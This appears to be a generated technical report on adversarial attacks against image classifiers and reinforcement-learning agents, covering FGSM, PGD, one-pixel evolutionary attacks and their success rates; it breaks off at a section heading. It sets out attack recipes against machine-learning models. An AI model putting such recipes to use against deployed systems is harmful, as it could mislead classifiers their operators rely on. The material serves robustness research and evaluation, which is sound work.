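# Adversarial attacks beyond the fast gradient sign method: few-pixel attacks and attacks on reinforcement learning agents

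## Gradient-sign perturbations and the ways another attack can be stronger

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In a common example, a neural network correctly classifies a photograph as a panda, but classifies it as a gibbon after an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The added pattern is called the perturbation. The problem is older than deep learning. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers found adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently worked out how to compute them for neural networks by following gradients.

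The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which appeared in 2014, made adversarial examples quick to compute. It moves every value of the input up or down by the same tiny amount and needs only one gradient computation. Some other attacks change only one or a few pixels, but by any amount. Others target agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for reward. A single wrong action by such an agent can ruin everything that follows. Whether any of these attacks is stronger than FGSM depends on what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model. A statement of these conditions is called a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 paper on testing defences, divides it into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

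### From a linear model to FGSM

It helps to begin with a model so simple that one can solve the attacker's problem exactly. Let the input $x$ have $n$ values and let the model compute $g(x) = w \cdot x$, a weighted sum. The attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ and may change no value by more than $\varepsilon$. The output then moves by

$$w \cdot \eta = w_1\eta_1 + w_2\eta_2 + \dots + w_n\eta_n .$$

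Each term depends on only one input value, so the attacker can maximize each term separately, raising the value by $\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and lowering it by $\varepsilon$ where the weight is negative. The best perturbation is therefore $\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, which increases the output by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of all $|w_i|$.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that this sum grows with the number of input values, $n$. If the weights have average size $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, even though no single value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. An image has thousands of values, so many individually invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output.

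A neural network is not a weighted sum, but near any given input one can approximate it by one. Take the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, the number that training drives down, which is large when a network with weights $\theta$ does badly on input $x$ with correct label $y$. To first order, adding $\eta$ changes the loss by $\nabla_x L \cdot \eta$. This is the linear problem again with the gradient in place of $w$, and the answer carries over:

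$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

That is FGSM. The gradient comes from back-propagation, the same routine that training uses, and one call is enough.

For logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a fixed S-shaped curve, the method is exact, meaning that no other change within the limit does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. It got 1.6% of the clean digits wrong and 99% of the digits that FGSM had altered with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. That limit is generous, but the pixels in this dataset, MNIST, are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits. On deeper networks the method is only approximate, but it still worked. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

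Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. If that were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie in one region where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports instead that they lie in different regions, and that networks are considerably less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM can succeed even if the linear explanation is wrong, because it only needs enough of the gradient signs at the original image to be right. But these measurements are a reason to expect it to miss adversarial examples that a more careful search would find.

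### Why many small steps beat one large one

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original input, and then moves the full distance $\varepsilon$ as though the gradient were constant. Suppose that raising one value increases the loss for the first 3/255 and decreases it after that. With $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, FGSM moves well past the peak. An attack that takes steps of 2/255 and recomputes the gradient after each one will overshoot slightly, reverse direction, and stay near the peak. Changing one part of an image can also reverse the direction in which another part must change to increase the loss.

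Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the systematic version of this. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced a forerunner, which repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size and clips the result after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the search from a random point near the original and wrote the update as

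$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection onto the allowed set. When the limit applies to each value separately, projection clips every value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original and to the valid pixel range. With a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original input, PGD reduces to FGSM. With $K$ steps it requires $K$ gradient computations, and each restart from a new random point requires another $K$.

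The standard measure of an attack's strength is robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly both with and without the attack. A stronger attack gives a lower figure. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network that they had trained to resist PGD, using images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten percentage points.

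When $\varepsilon$ is small, Mądry and colleagues note, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD. How far the gradient turns during an attack varies between networks. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) measured this in small clothing-image classifiers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between successive gradients at the start of the attack was 0.76 for one adversarially trained network and 0.20 for another, so in the second network a direction computed once is out of date almost immediately.

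The extreme case is gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients are a poor guide to finding them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) traced one form of it to adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs). The loss became sharply curved around the data points, so one-step attacks produced perturbations that didn't fool the model. Such a model looks robust to FGSM but may still be vulnerable to PGD.

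PGD can also be weaker than FGSM if it is set up badly. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small network that classifies network traffic as benign or malicious, and averaged its accuracy over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.3. The average was 0.713 under FGSM and 0.776 under PGD with ten steps of size 0.005. This is partly because ten steps of that size can move a value by at most 0.05, far less than the larger limits allowed. With steps of 0.05, PGD reduced the average to 0.679.

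To test how close a well-tuned PGD comes to the worst possible perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The conjecture applies to attackers who may change every pixel value a little, and does not carry over to attackers under another kind of limit.

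### Three budgets on one small image

A limit on the perturbation is called a budget, and three are common. An ℓ∞ budget, the $\varepsilon$ above, limits the largest change to any single value. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ0 budget limits how many pixels change, but each of those pixels can take any valid value. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) counts a pixel as changed if any of its colour channels changes, and this report does the same. An attack under an ℓ0 budget of $k$ pixels is called pixel-sparse.

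A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose one attacker moves every value by 8/255, or about 0.031, which is the most its ℓ∞ limit allows. The Euclidean length of this change is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. A second attacker, who may alter only one pixel, flips it from black to white. This moves three values by 1 each, so the length is √3, or about 1.73. The two changes are almost equal in Euclidean length, but neither is allowed under the other attacker's limit, because the single-pixel change moves values by about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit and the dense change alters all 1,024 pixels.

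Now suppose the model under attack is linear and its weights have an average size of 0.01. If every sign is chosen to move the output in the same direction, the dense change shifts the output by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. With random signs the changes would mostly cancel, and if every weight had size 0.01, the typical shift would be about 0.017. A pixel whose three weights are each 0.1 in size shifts the output by at most 0.3. Three such pixels can therefore shift it by up to 0.9, slightly less than the dense change, and four can shift it by up to 1.2.

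| Change to the image | Largest single change | Euclidean length | Pixels changed | Shift of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 1,024 | about 0.96 |
| One heavily weighted pixel, flipped | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | at most 0.3 |
| Four heavily weighted pixels, flipped | 1 | 3.46 | 4 | at most 1.2 |

The dense change therefore does more harm when the model has many small weights, and the sparse change does more when it has a few large ones. The effect of the sparse change also depends on each pixel's starting value. A mid-grey pixel can move by only 0.5 in either direction, so changing it has half the maximum effect.

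The best attack on a linear model depends on the perturbation budget, and FGSM is optimal only for an ℓ∞ budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker should move along the gradient itself instead of its sign, so that more influential input values change more. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, write this step as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,\nabla_x L / \lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2$, which has the same ℓ2 length as an FGSM step of size $\varepsilon$. Under an ℓ0 budget, the attacker should calculate how much each pixel could increase the loss within its allowed range, choose the $k$ pixels with the largest possible increases, and set them to the limits that produce those increases.

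On a real network, that last recipe runs into two difficulties. The first is that an ℓ0 budget, unlike an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, is not convex, so the average of two allowed perturbations may not be allowed. If one perturbation changes a pixel in the top left corner and another changes a pixel in the bottom right, their average changes two pixels and breaks a one-pixel budget. Gradient steps followed by projection suit convex sets, but they tend to get stuck under an ℓ0 budget.

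The other difficulty is that flipping a pixel is a large change, so a linear approximation of its effect may be badly wrong. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the error at $\lambda C/2$ for a pixel with $C$ colour channels, where $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient can change as that pixel's values change. Choosing which pixel to change is harder than choosing its new value. For the value, the attacker can still use the signs of the gradient as a guide, as in FGSM, and set each channel to 0 or 1, whichever direction increases the loss.

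### What the attacker knows

The discussion so far has assumed a white-box setting, in which the attacker has access to the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. NIST further divides black-box attacks by what those outputs contain. Some attackers see a confidence score for each class and can tell whether a small change helped. Others see only the final label and can't tell whether a change helped unless the label changes. In gray-box settings, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights.

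A black-box attacker can search by sending queries, and many methods estimate the missing gradient from how the model's scores change when the input changes slightly. The main burden is the number of queries, which is typically below 1,000 for recent techniques, according to NIST. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains a substitute model, uses full access to it to craft an adversarial input, and tries that input on the real target, which it often fools as well.

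Researchers mostly test defences in the white-box setting. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, a 2025 paper, explains that this setting permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately. The best white-box attack is at least as good as the best black-box one, because an attacker with full access can always ignore the gradients and run a black-box search. But where gradients are misleading, a black-box search can be stronger than an attack that uses them.

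### Agents, episodes and returns

An image classifier handles each image separately, so a mistake on one has no effect on the next. An agent acts over many steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a video game frame, and its policy, here a neural network, maps the observation to an action. Some policies always choose the same action for the same observation, while others assign a probability to each action. The action changes the state of the environment and earns a numerical reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return.

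In a simple example, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge in ten steps. It earns 1 for each step forward and nothing for standing still, and a step sideways drops it off the bridge and ends the episode. Without an attack, the agent walks straight across for a return of 10. An attacker then alters what the agent sees at the third step only. If the false observation makes the agent pause, the agent loses one reward and finishes with 9. If it makes the agent step sideways, the return is 2, because the agent loses the reward for that step and for the seven after it. In both cases, the attacker changes one observation and leaves the bridge itself unchanged.

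An observation attack changes what the agent sees but not the true state. FGSM needs little adjustment for this, and Huang and colleagues used it against agents playing Atari games. The same budgets limit the change to each altered observation, but the attacker also chooses which time steps to attack. The attacker may also have little time. In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out that a one-step attack may be the only feasible one for tasks that require as much computation as reinforcement learning.

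### Four meanings of "stronger"

The most direct way to compare two attacks is to fix the victim, the test inputs and the budget, and measure which attack succeeds more often. By this measure PGD is stronger than FGSM, by the ten points on CIFAR-10 given above. A fair test should also state the computing effort, since twenty steps take twenty times as much computation as one. Robust accuracy under any single attack is only an upper bound on the true figure, and it can be far too high. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.7$. An attacker who may move each value by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same grey, which leaves no classifier able to tell them apart, so the 70% reflected the weakness of FGSM at that setting.

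An attack may instead be stronger because it succeeds within a smaller budget or a different kind of budget. An attack that needs only 4/255 is stronger in the first sense than one that needs 8/255. The size of the budget matters a great deal. One of Durgule's networks, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1, kept a robust accuracy of 73.0% at that limit but only 8.4% at 0.2. Single-pixel attacks use a different kind of budget. They fool ordinary networks on some test images, but this does not rank them above or below FGSM, because neither attack could have made the other's changes. Their success can still reveal a gap in a defence. A model that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may have no protection against one white pixel, even though its ℓ∞ guarantee remains true.

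An attack can be stronger in practice because it requires less knowledge of the victim model. Suppose a white-box attack fools a model on 70% of inputs and a black-box attack fools it on 60%. The white-box attack gives a defender a better idea of the worst case, but the black-box attack may well be the greater worry, because a stranger could run it against a model behind a web interface.

The last way an attack can be stronger is by doing more harm per change, and the comparison depends on the unit of change. In the linear example, the dense perturbation shifts the output by less than a thousandth per pixel, while changing the heavily weighted pixel shifts it by 0.3, about 320 times as much. Per unit of Euclidean length, the dense change has the larger effect, 0.55 against 0.17. For an agent, the natural unit is the altered observation, and the harm is the return the agent loses. In the bridge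 example, an altered picture that causes a pause reduces the return by 1, and one that causes a fall reduces it by 8. An attacker who can tell when an altered frame would cause a fall may do more harm with that one frame than another attacker does by disturbing every frame slightly.

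## Changing one pixel by evolutionary search

The smallest possible ℓ0 budget is a single pixel. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) showed that this is enough to fool an image classifier on a substantial share of images. The attack is black-box and uses only the probability the network gives to each class, not gradients. It finds the pixel and its new colour by differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves them by trial and error. The search tests each candidate on the network itself, so it does not rely on a linear approximation, which can be badly wrong for a change as large as replacing a pixel's colour.

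### One generation by hand

A candidate is five numbers, (x, y, R, G, B), which give a pixel's position and its new red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 candidates, drawing positions uniformly at random from the whole image and colours from a normal distribution centred on 128, the middle of the 0–255 scale. To score a candidate, it makes that one change to the original image and queries the network. The score is the probability of the correct class, which the attack tries to lower, or, if the attacker wants a particular wrong class, the probability of that class, which it tries to raise.

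In each generation, every candidate faces one challenger, called its child. To make a child, the algorithm picks three members of the population at random, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and adds a scaled difference of two of them to the third:

$$\text{child} = a + F\,(b - c), \qquad F = 0.5.$$

Suppose $a$ = (12, 18, 250, 40, 20), $b$ = (20, 10, 240, 100, 60) and $c$ = (14, 16, 200, 120, 20). Then $b - c$ = (6, −6, 40, −20, 40), half of that is (3, −3, 20, −10, 20), and the child is (15, 15, 270, 30, 40). No colour value can exceed 255, so the program clips the red value to 255. The attacker takes the original image, sets the pixel at (15, 15) to the colour (255, 30, 40), and runs the network on the changed image to get its probabilities.

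Suppose the image shows a dog and the parent, (10, 20, 200, 30, 30), lowered the probability of "dog" to 0.62. The child replaces the parent if it lowers the probability to 0.48, but the attack discards the child if the result is 0.70. The parent is only the candidate that the child is compared with. None of its numbers go into the child, because this attack leaves out crossover, the step in which many versions of differential evolution mix the parent's numbers with the child's.

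The step size adjusts automatically. The candidates start far apart, so their differences are large and the children land all over the image. As candidates gather around a weak spot, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. The one-to-one contests slow this gathering because a mediocre candidate in a far corner survives until its own child beats it. A contest among all 400 would soon fill the population with near-copies of the current best.

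The preprint has a plus sign between $b$ and $c$, almost certainly a misprint. Su, Vargas and Sakurai print the same sign in a follow-up paper, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), but describe the term in words as a difference. A plus sign would also make little sense with $F$ = 0.5, because the average child would sit at twice the population's average position, which is just outside the image for a population spread evenly over a 32-pixel-wide image.

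The search runs for at most 100 generations and stops early if the probabilities pass a set threshold. With 400 children per generation, one attack uses up to 40,000 queries, plus 400 to score the starting population.

### Success rates and the images behind them

In their best-known results, Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks, using 500 images per network from the CIFAR-10 test set distributed by Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Changing one pixel altered the label the network assigned to 63.5% to 72.9% of the images. A higher success rate means a stronger attack, the reverse of robust accuracy.

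These figures are probably raised by the altered images in Kaggle's version and by the inclusion of images that the networks already misclassified, for which the attack tried to change the network's incorrect label. On the original test set, using only correctly classified images, the success rate fell to between 22.6% and 35.2%.

| Network | Kaggle images, misclassified ones included | Original images, correctly classified only | Random pixels, Kaggle images | Average queries, Kaggle images |
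|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.7% | 22.6% | 49.7% | 16,000 |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 35.2% | 41.7% | 12,400 |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 31.4% | 15.6% | 20,000 |

Su and colleagues also allowed more attempts in the Kaggle experiment, running nine targeted attacks on each image, one for each wrong class, and counting the attack as successful if any of them worked. A single targeted attack succeeded only 17% to 23% of the time. But the extra attempts probably do not explain the lower success rate on the original images. When they repeated the nine-attack procedure on 300 original images, with a smaller population and fewer generations, it succeeded on 22.7% to 32.0% of them, almost the same as with one untargeted attack. They attribute the lower rate to the networks classifying the cleaner original images more accurately and with more confidence.

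In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) later ran the attack with the original search settings on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, again counting only those the network had classified correctly. The attack succeeded on 33% of images for a ResNet, a deep network with shortcut connections, and 59% for LeNet, a much smaller and older design. A success rate of about a third is therefore a reasonable expectation for an ordinary convolutional network on small images, though the rate varies a good deal between networks.

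Larger images are harder to attack. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack fooled AlexNet on 16.04% of 150 images. That is about 24 images, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 23%. The wrong class that AlexNet predicted had an average probability of only 22.91%. Such low confidence is to be expected, because the score rewards only a fall in the probability of the correct class, so the attack can succeed without giving any wrong class a high probability.

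The reported success rates changed between versions of the paper, so a quotation needs to name the version. An early preprint gave 73.8% on CIFAR-10, from one network. In the February 2018 version, Su and colleagues averaged over three networks and reported 68.36% on CIFAR-10 and 41.22% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure came from 600 images, at 5.5% confidence. The 2019 journal version replaced these rates with 67.97% and 16.04%. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) supports the lower ImageNet figure with an independent re-run, which reached 15.4% for AlexNet on 1,000 images with up to 40,000 queries each. With 10,000 queries, the rates were 11.1% for a version of VGG16 and 7.1% for Inception-v3.

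### What the evolution adds and what it costs

If vulnerable pixels are common, an attacker might find one by guessing. Su and colleagues tested this by changing random pixels to random colours. Guessing fooled the All Convolutional Network on 49.7% of the Kaggle images, against 68.7% for differential evolution, but it fooled VGG16 on only 15.6%, against 63.5%. The search therefore matters much more on some networks than on others, but how much more is unclear because Su and colleagues describe the baseline inconsistently. They report 100 random tries per image, but also say that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If 100 is right, the All Convolutional Network misclassified half of the images within 100 guesses, which would be another sign that the Kaggle set is easy, and differential evolution had far more evaluations than guessing did.

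The attack averaged 12,400 to 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 25,600 on ImageNet. FGSM needs one gradient computation, and NIST reports that recent black-box techniques generally need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attack would be awkward to run against a service that charges for queries or watches for thousands of nearly identical images.

Evolution may not be the best use of so many queries on a small image. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* points out that if each colour channel may only go to one of its two extremes, the number of possible one-pixel changes is eight times the number of pixels. That is about 401,000 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, but only 8,192 for a 32 × 32 image. An attacker could therefore try every such change on the smaller image with fewer queries than the evolutionary attack uses on average,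 though this would miss cases where only an intermediate colour works. Evolution is worthwhile on large images, where successes tend to come early. In the ImageNet re-run, half of the successful attacks on AlexNet finished within 785 queries, and most of the total queries went to images on which the attack never succeeded.

### Whether one pixel is stronger than FGSM

In the paper's comparison, FGSM succeeded far more often than the one-pixel attack. On Network in Network, the one-pixel attack succeeded on 35.2% of images and FGSM on 93.7%. On VGG16, the rates were 31.4% and 90.9%. The paper reports that the one-pixel attack changed 1 pixel and FGSM changed 1,024, but it gives no value for FGSM's $\varepsilon$, so the comparison does not hold the size of the change fixed by any measure. The caption says that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images", which success rates of 35.2%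 and 31.4% do not support.

The one-pixel attack has the advantage of not needing the model's weights or gradients. The attacker does need the probability the model assigns to each class, not just the winning label. They must also be able to change any pixel in the image, not just a fixed one, because the search can try any pixel before settling on the one to change.

The attack changes its one pixel by a large amount. On average it moved each colour channel of that pixel by 123 to 145 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and by 158 on ImageNet, which is about half the range or more. That is at least 15 times the limit of 8 levels under which Mądry and colleagues tested their networks. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the average change on CIFAR-10 has a Euclidean length of at least 0.84, which can be well below the 1.74 produced by changing every channel of every pixel by 8/255. A person can often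 see the altered pixel in a small image, and Su and colleagues conceded in their follow-up that the change can be hard to hide because it is concentrated in one place.

*Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2019) compares one-pixel changes with small, dense changes across the whole image, using black-box searches for both on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Changing one pixel by any amount fooled a ResNet on 24% of images, while changing every value by at most one level out of 255 fooled it on 33%. The dense change has about an eighth of the Euclidean length of the largest possible one-pixel change (the paper gives 12%). The order was reversed for CapsNet, a network built on a different principle, which was fooled on 21% of images by the one-pixel change and 13% by the dense change. With only 100 images neither gap is certain, but the reversal supports the paper's conclusion that a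 robustness test needs both kinds of change, because a network's weakness to one does not predict its weakness to the other.

Su and colleagues also used their result to question Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, which is that many tiny effects add up. A one-pixel attack has no such tiny effects to add up, so the explanation cannot cover every adversarial example. It could still be right for FGSM, since a model can have many small weights whose effects add up and also a few large ones.

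### Five pixels, each changed less

The follow-up paper traded more pixels for a fainter change. Su and colleagues allowed five pixels and put the size of the change into the score:

$$\text{score} = 0.25\,P + 0.75\,C,$$

where $P$ is the probability of the correct class, $C$ measures the average change to the altered pixels, and lower is better. The heavier weight goes to $C$ because the search finds it much easier to lower the probability than to keep the change small.

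When the attack changed five pixels instead of one, the average change per pixel on CIFAR-10 fell to between 15 and 25 levels per channel. The attack still succeeded on about 72% of images for the All Convolutional Network, 78% for Network in Network and 56% to 61% for VGG16. On two of the three networks, even the total change over five pixels was well below that of the one-pixel attack. For Network in Network, it was about 74 levels per channel, compared with 133 for a single pixel. These success rates are not comparable with the 22.6% to 35.2% above, because this experiment also started from whatever label the network gave, right or wrong. On ImageNet, altering five pixels by an average of only 2.4 levels changed AlexNet's label on 31.9% of 250 images. Because the alteration was so small, many of these images must already have been near the boundary between two classes.

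The paper also tested adding crossover to the search, which did not clearly improve the success rate or reduce the size of the change. That makes sense if a colour works only at a particular position, because a child that inherits its position from one candidate and its colour from another loses the pairing that made each effective. Lowering $F$ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the change from 24.7 to 20.3 levels and lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. Later attacks choose a handful of pixels by other methods, some of which use gradients.

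### How one pixel reaches the output

The way a convolutional network spreads each pixel's influence helps explain how one pixel in a thousand can outweigh the rest. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below, called its receptive field. With 3 × 3 patches, one pixel feeds into 9 positions in the first layer, 25 in the second and 49 in the third, so after 16 such layers a pixel near the centre can influence every position across a 32 × 32 grid.

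Vargas and Su measured this influence by running a ResNet on the original and altered images and subtracting the outputs of each layer. A layer has many filters, each with its own grid of outputs, so at each position they kept either the largest difference across the filters or the average. They called the result a propagation map. In one successful attack, the difference started as a small spot and spread. By the last layer it strongly affected more than a quarter of the grid, with values close to the largest that the layer produced for the original image.

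But spreading alone does not explain success. Some failed attacks faded out, but others spread as far as successful ones. Two failed attacks had similar maps, yet one lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52% and the other only from 100% to 99%. The average map for 318 successful attacks was nearly indistinguishable from the average for 682 failed ones, except that the failures tended to start farther from the centre and spread more evenly. A propagation map shows that a single pixel can disturb the whole network, but not whether the disturbance pushes the prediction toward another class.

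In their other experiment, Vargas and Su took each successful attack and made the same colour change at a different pixel. This worked in 3.1% of cases on the ResNet and 4.9% on LeNet when the new pixel was chosen at random, and in 31.3% and 33.1% when it was one of the eight adjacent pixels. They concluded that the vulnerable part is the receptive field, not the individual pixel. Two pixels side by side do share most of the units they feed into, since with 3 × 3 patches they have six of their nine patch positions in common. But about two thirds of the attacks failed after a shift of one pixel.

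### Resizing, compression and cameras

That sensitivity to position matters in practice because an image usually goes through several processing steps before it reaches a network. For ImageNet, Su and colleagues converted each photograph from JPEG to PNG, a lossless format, and resized it to 227 × 227 before attacking it. Their attacker therefore controls the exact values that enter the network, unlike someone who uploads a photograph.

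If a system shrinks a 908 × 908 photograph to 227 × 227 by keeping one pixel from each 4 × 4 block, an altered pixel chosen at random has a 1 in 16 chance of surviving. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can alter one of those, and the change survives in full. If the system averages each block instead, a change of 120 levels to one pixel shrinks to 7.5, and the attacker would have to alter all 16 pixels by 120 levels to restore the original effect.

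JPEG compression cuts an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. An isolated bright pixel spreads over all 64 patterns, so a brightness change of 120 levels adds less than 30 to any one of them. Where the rounding step is 60 or more, as it can be for fine detail, rounding removes such a small contribution unless the picture already has detail of the same kind there. Heavy compression therefore turns the changed pixel into a faint smudge, while light compression may leave much of the change intact.

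Attacking through a camera is harder still. The printed or displayed dot would have to line up with one point of the sensor, stay sharp through the lens and keep its colour under the available lighting. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists moving from digital to physical attacks among the field's open questions. Su and colleagues did not expect their attack to withstand smoothing or colour reduction any better than other few-pixel attacks, though they objected that such preprocessing takes time and may reduce accuracy. The realistic target is a system that accepts exact pixel values at the network's own resolution. Researchers assumed the same access when they tried single-pixel changes on game-playing agents.

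### Newer networks and better searches

Most of these figures were measured on old model designs, and few exist for newer ones. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of one-pixel attacks from 2017 to early 2026. Most used small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 and conventional convolutional networks. Almost none provided standardised measurements on vision transformers, which many current image models use and which relate all parts of an image to one another instead of scanning it patch by patch. They warn against reading this gap as evidence that newer models are safer or weaker.

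*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such a measurement. It reports attacks on three very small transformers and two convolutional networks, using the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images and allowing 900 seconds per image. Differential evolution changed the label in 4% to 9% of cases on the transformers, 21% on ResNet18 and 33% on VGG16. Taken alone, these results would suggest that transformers resist the attack.

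Hong and colleagues also ran a white-box search, which records the comparisons the network makes while processing an image, then uses a constraint solver to look for an input that would reverse the result of one of them. They gave both methods the same one-pixel budget and time limit. The solver-based search succeeded on 40% to 54% of the images for the transformers, 85% for ResNet18 and 75% for VGG16.

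| Network | Differential evolution | Solver-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one layer | 4% | 46% |
| Transformer, two layers | 8% | 54% |
| Transformer, eight blocks | 9% | 40% |
| ResNet18 | 21% | 85% |
| VGG16 | 33% | 75% |

Across all 500 pairs of model and image, the solver succeeded 236 times where evolution failed, and evolution succeeded 11 times where the solver failed. The test set included images that the models already misclassified, so the absolute rates are probably somewhat high, but both methods faced the same images. A failed evolutionary search is therefore weak evidence that an image is safe, and the success rates reported from 2017 onward are best read as lower limits. When Hong and colleagues assigned random values to the pixel that their method had selected for the two-layer transformer, the attack succeeded only 1% to 5% of the time. The harmful values seem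 to occupy a small part of the range, which would explain how an evolutionary search can miss them.

The search is even weaker when it is run with too few queries. Torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks, includes a version of the one-pixel attack that defaults to a population of 10 and 10 steps. This allows about 110 queries per image, compared with 40,400 under the original settings. A developer who uses the defaults may report that a model withstands the one-pixel attack after trying less than 0.3% of the original number of queries.

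## Choosing a handful of pixels with and without gradients

Trying all eight extreme colours at every position is feasible for one pixel of a 32 × 32 image, but not for five. There are about 9 × 10¹² sets of five positions, and about 3 × 10¹⁷ combinations of positions and colours. Practical attacks therefore start from a set of pixels and improve it step by step. They differ in whether they use gradients to choose the next step, and in whether they check that a step helped before keeping it.

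### How wrong the gradient can be about one pixel

Gradient steps followed by projection tend to get stuck when at most $k$ pixels may change, because the set of allowed images is not convex. After each step, the projection resets all but the $k$ most-changed pixels to their original values. A pixel that was reset starts again from zero, so it rarely overtakes one whose change has accumulated over several steps. Swapping one pixel for another without exceeding the budget requires undoing the old change completely before starting the new one, which usually makes the attack worse in the meantime.

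An attacker can avoid this by replacing the whole pixel at once, but the gradient is a poor guide to so large a change. Let the margin $m$ be the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so that a negative margin means a misclassification. Suppose the attacker changes one pixel by $v$, a list of $C$ numbers, one for each colour channel. If $g$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to that pixel's values, the linear approximation predicts a change of $g \cdot v$. By the bound from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the true change, $\Delta m$, satisfies

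$$\left|\Delta m - g \cdot v\right| \le \frac{\lambda C}{2}.$$

Since $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient can change, the gradient may be off by up to $\lambda d$ after the pixel has moved a distance $d$. Over the whole move, these errors add up to at most $\lambda \lVert v \rVert^2/2$. No channel can move by more than 1, so $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is at most $C$.

For a colour image with $\lambda = 0.2$, the prediction can be off by up to 0.3. If the gradient predicts that changing a new pixel will lower the margin by 0.5, the true fall is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the change certainly helps. If it predicts a fall of 0.2, the margin might instead rise by 0.1. We can be certain which of two candidate pixels lowers the margin more only if their predictions differ by more than 0.6. If each channel changes by 8/255, the maximum error is about 1,000 times smaller.

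The paper measures directly how well the predictions match the truth, without estimating $\lambda$ for any network. It uses images that had withstood several hundred steps of an attack. On two undefended networks, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was slightly negative, at −0.09 for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and −0.21 for an ImageNet ResNet-50. The signs of the gradient were more useful. Setting each channel to the extreme indicated by its gradient's sign gave the best of the eight extreme colours in 23% and 21% of cases, against 12.5% by chance. The gradient may be more reliable on images that are easier to attack than these.

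### Early attempts with saliency maps and flat boundaries

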